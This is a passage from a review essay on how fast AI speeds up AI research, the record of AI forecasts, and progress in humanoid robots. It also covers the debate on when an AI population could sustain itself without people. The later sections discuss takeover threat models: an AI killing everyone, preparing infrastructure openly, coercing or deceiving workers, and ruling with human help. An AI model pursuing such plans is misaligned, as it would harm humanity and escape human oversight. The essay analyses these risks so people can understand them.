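| Measure | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

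*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the current acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The measure also favours tasks with clear answers, where models improve fastest. Still, METR took no payment from Anthropic, and a doubling matters for company policy because Anthropic's safety rules set a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. The company has told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already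 has (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

The estimate is also relevant to the argument about chips. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculates that AI alone has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. In the production function above, reaching 1.7 with extra labour alone would take 2.9 times the labour if σ is 1, and 5.7 times if σ is 0.5. If σ is 0.5, Anthropic would already be at 85% of its ceiling, and more automation would soon add little. METR's failure to find a bottleneck is some evidence against a ceiling that close. But Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year, so its experience is little evidence of what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing.

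METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a more controlled test. Participants had eight working hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model, and METR randomly assigned them Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 matched the eight-hour Opus 4.6 result in about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This compares two models, so the gain over working without AI could be larger. The study was a pilot with a single task that was easy to score. It does show one way labour can replace computing, since a program that runs in half the time lets the same chips do twice as many experiments.

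It has become difficult to compare people who use AI with people who work without it. METR found that early-2025 tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that when METR began a second trial in August 2025, many developers refused to join because they did not want to work without AI. Those who refused probably gained most from the tools, so the trial is likely to underestimate the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part.

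### Forecasts and their record

The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts sharply after METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term roughly means AI so capable that a company would rather use it with no human researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. They also put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

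| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the trend in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the trend in how much staff say AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |
| Extending the trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
| The group's full model, limited to runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The methods are less independent than they look, because several rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own data. METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were only 1.3-fold, in which case AI's share would be about 1.2-fold. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November at less than 4%. The February date therefore comes from runs that were very unlikely under the model. Lifland and colleagues say they published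 quickly and may have made errors, though they doubt any would change the main conclusion.

Todd scored 18 months of earlier predictions and found that most had underestimated the pace of progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, and the general public did worst, while AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Todd himself forecast that models would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a mathematics problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems by around 2054. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of those problems in September 2026.

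Other forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI found that the median forecast in a survey about 2025 was close on most benchmarks. For FrontierMath, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. Some forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their own *AI 2027* scenario, an estimate later revised to 75%.

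Forecasters were more accurate about the wider economy. Todd, like most of them, expected no large effects on output or employment by now, and says that none have appeared. Narayanan and Kapoor would predict roughly this, since they think AI is invented faster than it is adopted. Revenue fits their view less well. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Customers evidently value the products, even if the gains do not yet show up in national statistics.

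### Which kinds of work will wait longest?

The premises apply to different kinds of work to very different degrees.

| Work | Can software check the result? | Most likely cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematical proofs | yes | very little |
| Speeding up programs and running AI experiments | mostly | chips and time for experiments |
| Commercial software | partly | review for quality and security |
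| Tax, law and consulting | rarely | expert review, then slow organisations |
| Choosing research directions | rarely | poor judgment and slow feedback |
| Driving, medicine and large payments | rarely before harm occurs | rare errors and regulation |

The work in the last row of the table needs very high reliability, but the work in the first two rows needs it much less. Checking takes a lot of effort mainly in the middle rows, where a wrong result can look finished. Slow organisations delay automation most in established professions and hardly at all inside an AI company. Choosing research directions is the hardest case to judge, because errors are tolerable but feedback can take months. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor told MIT Technology Review he was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks.

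Unreliability and cost will therefore probably delay autonomous AI by years in much of the economy, but they are a weak reason to expect a similar delay in AI research. Faster AI research could then produce more reliable agents for everyone else, although a hospital, for example, would still need time to test them.

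## Could AI systems keep themselves going without people?

If every person disappeared, today's AI systems would probably stop within weeks, because nobody would be running the power grid. In January 2026 Cotra proposed a milestone she calls a self-sufficient AI population. This is a set of AI systems, along with the chips, power stations, factories and robots they depend on, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

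The definition depends on what work AI systems already do, as well as what they can do. An AI might be able to run every power station in the world, but if people were still running them on the day everyone died, it might not take over in time. Cotra considers this an advantage. She expects companies to hand over the work soon after AI can do it, and people who doubt that disagree with her about what will happen.

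### What self-sufficiency would require

At first, the AI systems could make more copies of themselves just by improving their software, since smaller models take up less hardware. After that, they would need a whole industry:

- robots to maintain, repair and eventually replace chips, cooling equipment and buildings
- a working power grid and, later, new sources of power
- mines for high-purity quartz and other materials, and substitutes when a source runs out
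- factories that turn the quartz into silicon wafers and the wafers into chips
- more robots, and robots that can mend them
- protection against rare disasters, such as a solar storm that damages the grid, and against the industry's own pollution.

Cotra thinks AI systems might manage all this within five years and more likely than not will within ten. She expects AI to automate AI research first. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she argues that the resulting systems could probably learn new skills, including physical ones, from far less data than today's models need. She also doubts that regulation or habit would delay the AI industry for more than a couple of years once the abilities exist, because the industry is lightly regulated and keen to automate. If a supplier moved too slowly, an AI company could take over the supplier's work.

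Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots for years, debated Cotra in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026). He puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, with a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. About six years before the debate, he watched small wheeled robots deliver lunches at George Mason University and wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. They needed no technical breakthrough to do so, and the company that makes them has grown a great deal since then, but the robots are still uncommon.

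### Is the problem the robot's body or its brain?

Lee's first objection is that robots cannot handle objects as people do. A human hand has roughly 20 to 27 degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move, according to McKinsey's *Humanoid robots*, and its skin is full of touch sensors. Picking something up without crushing it takes the right force. Cotra replies that the main thing robots lack is probably intelligence, in which case better AI would make existing robots far more useful.

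One way to test this is to have a person control a robot remotely. If the robot then does a job well, its hardware can handle that job. Understanding AI (2026), Lee's newsletter, gives two examples that favour Cotra. Tesla's humanoid robots served drinks at an event in 2024, apparently with people controlling them. The company Physical Intelligence repeatedly steered its robots through household tasks to produce training examples, including 176 successful ones for turning a sock inside out. The robots' hardware could evidently do these tasks, but when the software took over, it succeeded only 52% of the time and usually took four to ten times as long as a person.

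But remote control does not always work well. At a training centre in southern China, an experienced trainer using a headset and hand controllers needs about 50 attempts to get one usable movement from a humanoid, and a novice needs 300, according to the Reuters special report *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (2026). Since people were in control, poor software can't be the whole explanation. The controllers and the robots' hands may also be part of the problem. Still, the industry executives and researchers Reuters interviewed mostly agreed with Cotra that Chinese hardware is excellent and that the robots lack intelligence.

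A lack of data about touch could limit the software too. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that AI has no such data to learn from because engineers don't yet have sensors good enough to record what a hand feels. Others reply that robots could use different senses, much as self-driving cars use laser scanners to make up for cameras that are worse than human eyes. Lee also concedes that robots with crude hands could do most jobs if someone redesigned the world's machines to suit them, for example with bigger knobs.

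Robot software is improving quickly. In August 2026 the company Generalist announced a model that could do a new task after one human demonstration, and another company, Skild AI, soon reported the same for tasks lasting up to ten minutes. If these results hold up outside the companies' own tests, they would remove much of the training effort that has made robots impractical for varied work.

### Robots on real jobs

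Robots now match people on a few narrow jobs. In a ten-hour contest at the company Figure AI, a humanoid sorted 12,732 packages and an intern sorted 12,924, according to heise online's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment*. On a line that makes seat-belt parts, a robot tapped holes in as little as 12.9 seconds per cycle, compared with 18 for a worker (Xinhua, *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor*, 2026). Other results are much weaker. UBTech, a leading Chinese manufacturer, said in January that its humanoids were only 30% to 50% as productive as people, and only on certain tasks such as stacking boxes (Ngo, *Humanoid robots only half as efficient as humans*, 2026). BMW's head of logistics in South Carolina said in August that the humanoids the company was testing there were still slower than people (Carscoops, *Walking, Talking Factory Robots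 Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*, 2026).

Even a very reliable robot needs someone nearby. According to IIoT World, the Chinese company AGIBOT reports a success rate above 99.9% for a robot that loads 310 tablets an hour into test machines. At exactly 99.9%, it would fail about once every three hours. A worker can fix a misplaced tablet in seconds, but if nobody is there, the whole line may stop.

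Robots are far less capable at repair than at sorting and loading. Epoch AI reviewed the abilities of autonomous robots of any shape and found that some pick and move warehouse goods with more than 99% reliability. But nobody had shown a robot connecting the cables inside a computer case, and the best attempt at assembling flat-pack furniture left a person to put in the screws. A technician who replaces a server or a pump has to reach into cramped spaces, use tools and handle loose cables. Robots' ability to match people at sorting and loading is therefore poor evidence that they could keep a data centre running.

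### Breakdowns and repairs

Lee considers durability an even bigger obstacle than hands. A human body can work for decades, but a prototype robot may run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. He argues that nobody will buy a robot if its elbow motor wears out every week.

Public data don't show how often humanoid robots break down. Agility Robotics says its Digit robots have worked for more than 65,000 hours in total, according to The Robot Report, but Robotics Press found no independently verified figures for the time between failures (*Agility Robotics*). Makers of conventional factory robots claim 40,000 to 100,000 hours between failures, according to Sickler's *The fake news about robots and their reliability* (2019). Figure's best-known factory trial, at BMW, lasted about 1,250 hours over 11 months, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot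 Reality Check* (2026). That is too short to show whether a humanoid can last 40,000 hours.

Individual fault reports mostly support Lee. An expert quoted by Understanding AI says the G1, a popular humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, can carry light loads for five to 15 minutes before it needs about ten minutes to cool down. Some of Agility's robots began to fall over when they crouched, because a circuit board in the leg had slowly bent until a cable came loose. The fault appeared only after thousands of steps, so a short demonstration would not have revealed it.

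Manufacturers are trying to make their robots more durable. Reflex Robotics wants its robots' joints to last 20 million bends, according to Life.ru's *Дорогие и недостаточно надёжные* (2026), a summary of an article in The Economist. A joint that bent every three seconds for 20 hours a day would reach that number in about two years and three months.

Frequent breakdowns would make a robot a bad purchase, but they need not prevent a fleet of robots from maintaining itself. What matters is how much of the fleet's working time goes on repairs:

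share of time spent on repairs = hours of robot work per repair / working hours between breakdowns

Suppose a person could repair a robot in four hours and another robot would take five times as long, or 20 hours.

| Working hours between breakdowns | Share of the fleet's time spent on repairs |
|---|---|
| 20 (about a day) | 100% |
| 140 (about a week) | 14% |
| 1,000 | 2% |
| 40,000 | 0.05% |

If each repair took a day of robot work, robots that broke down daily would spend all their time on repairs, while robots that broke down weekly could spend 86% of their time on other work. This calculation leaves out making spare parts, which could take much more work than fitting them. It also assumes that robots can do the repairs, and no current robot seems close to that.

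### From thousands of robots to millions

Lee thinks that once a robot with human abilities exists, it would take another 10 to 20 years to build the 100 million or one billion that might be needed. Cotra asked whether it would be right to extend the trend if robots were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee largely agreed that manufacturing becomes predictable once it takes off, but said nobody can predict when robots will become reliable enough for that to happen.

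Production of humanoid robots is growing quickly, though nobody knows exactly how many exist. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists worldwide shipment estimates of 19,100 and 22,000, and a Chinese industry group's claim that Chinese companies alone shipped more than 30,000. Counterpoint Research (2026), the source of the 22,000 estimate, says shipments nearly quadrupled from a year earlier and expects more than 50,000 for the whole year. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports that Counterpoint's count had passed 38,000 by the end of September.

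If manufacturers built 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and doubled production every year, the total would pass 10 million in 2033 and 100 million at the end of 2036. That is close to the end of Cotra's ten years, so doubling would barely be fast enough if self-sufficiency required 100 million humanoids. Market analysts expect somewhat slower growth. IDC (2026) forecasts 510,000 shipments in 2030, whereas doubling would give 800,000.

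Few of these robots do industrial work so far. Counterpoint Research found that 13% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of the year went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics. Most of the growth since then has come from parks, shops and other public places. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) reports that more than 70% went to industrial or commercial users, but "commercial" may well include robots that greet shoppers. Lee said in the debate that a rapid rise in numbers would be a sign he was wrong, even if the robots were not amazing. The near-fourfold growth is some evidence against him, but robots that greet shoppers are weak evidence of demand for robot workers.

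Humanoids are only a small part of automation. China made 12,800 humanoids and 556,000 industrial robots in 2025, according to MERICS, a research institute in Berlin. Cotra would count progress with any kind of machine. Lee expects specialised machines to stay cheaper for most jobs, with a person beside them to carry parts and clear jams. He therefore thinks a boom in specialised robots could leave AI just as dependent on people.

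### Unwritten knowledge and the last 1% of tasks

Lee also points to tacit knowledge. If everyone in the chip industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge beforehand, because automating the work is profitable. She adds that future systems may learn so efficiently that they could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error.

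Lee doubts that replacing the remaining staff in chip factories would be very profitable. The factories have already automated most routine work, so replacing the staff would save wages but might not produce chips any faster. Cotra replies that the gain would come from building more factories, since demand for AI chips already exceeds what TSMC can make. TSMC's trouble finding skilled workers in Arizona supports this. Collier points out that the incentive to automate is much weaker for the thousands of smaller suppliers that make valves, solvents or bearings. For these suppliers, Cotra relies on general-purpose robots, which she expects to learn many physical skills at once from broad training, as language models learned programming, conversation and history.

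Lee's last objection concerns the few tasks in a job that would still need a person, such as climbing telephone poles or threading cables through crawl spaces. A robot may do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but someone has to be there for the rest. Suppose 10,000 sites each needed human hands 1% of the time. At any moment, that would be enough work for only 100 people. But if help had to arrive within minutes, each site would need its own person on duty. Covering every hour of the week would then take more than 40,000 people, each working 40 hours a week.

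Cotra accepts that the final step may need fully humanoid robots or something more exotic. She gives some weight to a different route, in which very intelligent AI directs laboratory work and develops tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Such machines would avoid most of the problems with hands, spare parts and remote mines. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades. The 2026 data on robots can't resolve this part of their disagreement because it doesn't bear on this route.

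### Would an AI that killed everyone doom itself?

AI Impacts finds AI's dependence on people partly reassuring. It responds to a scenario from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, in which everyone on Earth dies in the same second. It argues that an AI with long-term goals would have to survive to pursue them, which would require electricity and, within some years, new chips. If the AI killed everyone before it had proved that it could supply both, it would probably destroy itself too.

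An AI might try to work out the missing skills afterwards, but AI Impacts replies that its whole future would then depend on abilities it had never tested. The risk is greatest with electricity, which could fail within weeks. Losing the supply of new chips would leave more time. If an AI population needed only 1% of the computing power that existed in January 2026, and chips failed at a constant rate, enough chips would survive for about 37 years if their average life was eight years, or about 13 years if it was 2.8. Old chips may fail faster, and robots would have to collect and install the surviving ones. Still, one reader objected that the AI Impacts argument overlooks partial solutions of this kind, and the objection seems fair.

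A more careful AI could prepare first. AI Impacts thinks people would notice, since a chip factory or a power grid is much harder to hide than a bad intention. That is a good argument against secret preparation, but much of the preparation may not have to be secret. If Cotra is right about the incentives, companies that want cheaper chips will build automated mines, factories and power stations themselves and test them thoroughly.

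The AI could also persuade or force skilled workers to keep the system going until it no longer needed them. AI Impacts considers this hard because the workers are spread across many countries and all the essential ones would have to cooperate. However, most of them already work for wages and would need little persuading if they didn't know whom they were working for. This plan is compatible with the argument because it keeps many people alive for as long as the AI needs them.

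Finally, an AI might not care whether it survived. AI Impacts answers that an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seize power or kill anyone. This is true of many short-term goals but not all, and AI Impacts acknowledges that some people kill others and then themselves. An AI could also care about survival but misjudge its chances. Current models are often overconfident about simple facts, and no model has experience of running a world without people. Dependence on people therefore gives a careful AI a reason to wait, but it does not protect people from a reckless or mistaken one.

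### Holding power with human help

An AI would not have to be self-sufficient to take control. Human rulers depend on farmers and power workers, and Cotra thinks an AI could likewise hold power securely while people still did essential physical work. She therefore argues that developers should not wait for self-sufficient AI before taking measures to keep AI under control.

People who do essential work have some power over an AI that needs them, but that power may be hard to use. They would have to know what was happening and agree to act together. If they shut down the grid, they would also cut off their own water, heating and hospitals.

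Lee can imagine a society in which an AI makes all the important decisions and people wear cameras and follow its instructions through earpieces. He hopes people would refuse to live this way, but he thinks it will become technically possible at least a decade before robots can do everything people do, which would put it well before his median date for self-sufficiency.

### How many people does AI need?

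Cotra suggests measuring AI's dependence by how many people a given AI population needs and what skills those people must have. She guesses that the current population needs tens of millions of people. She asked Lee about a much later stage, in which millions of robots do most of the work and about a thousand unskilled people follow an AI's instructions. Lee thinks this would still take far more people, perhaps tens of millions, because of the scattered tasks that robots can't finish. Cotra thinks a few thousand could plausibly be enough.

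Nobody has mapped the whole system, so these numbers are guesses. A few of the workforce figures are known, such as TSMC's 80,000 employees and the 120,000 power-line workers in the United States, but adding them up would not settle whom to count. AI chips use roughly 0.3% of the world's electricity, but powering them could take more than 0.3% of the work of running the grid, because crews have to maintain the whole length of a power line even if only a little of its electricity goes to a data centre. The count also depends on whether it includes the people who feed and house those crews, and on whether the AI population has to grow or only survive for a few years.

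Cotra proposes a related measure in Planned Obsolescence, based on how much output an industry would lose without people. Every major industry today would lose all of it. An industry reaches what she calls "adequacy" once machines could produce anything at all on their own. It reaches "parity" once losing the AI would slow production more than losing the people would. AI could reach parity in chip production and still need thousands of people to do it well.

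A count of the people AI needs would be most useful as a warning sign. While AI needs tens of millions of people, a hostile AI would depend on the cooperation of much of society. Cotra points out that if it needed only a few thousand, it could rely on volunteers or people it had coerced. Their skills matter too. Ten thousand lithography engineers could stop chip production by refusing to work, because nobody else knows how to do their jobs, but the same number of people who only follow instructions through an earpiece would be much easier to replace.
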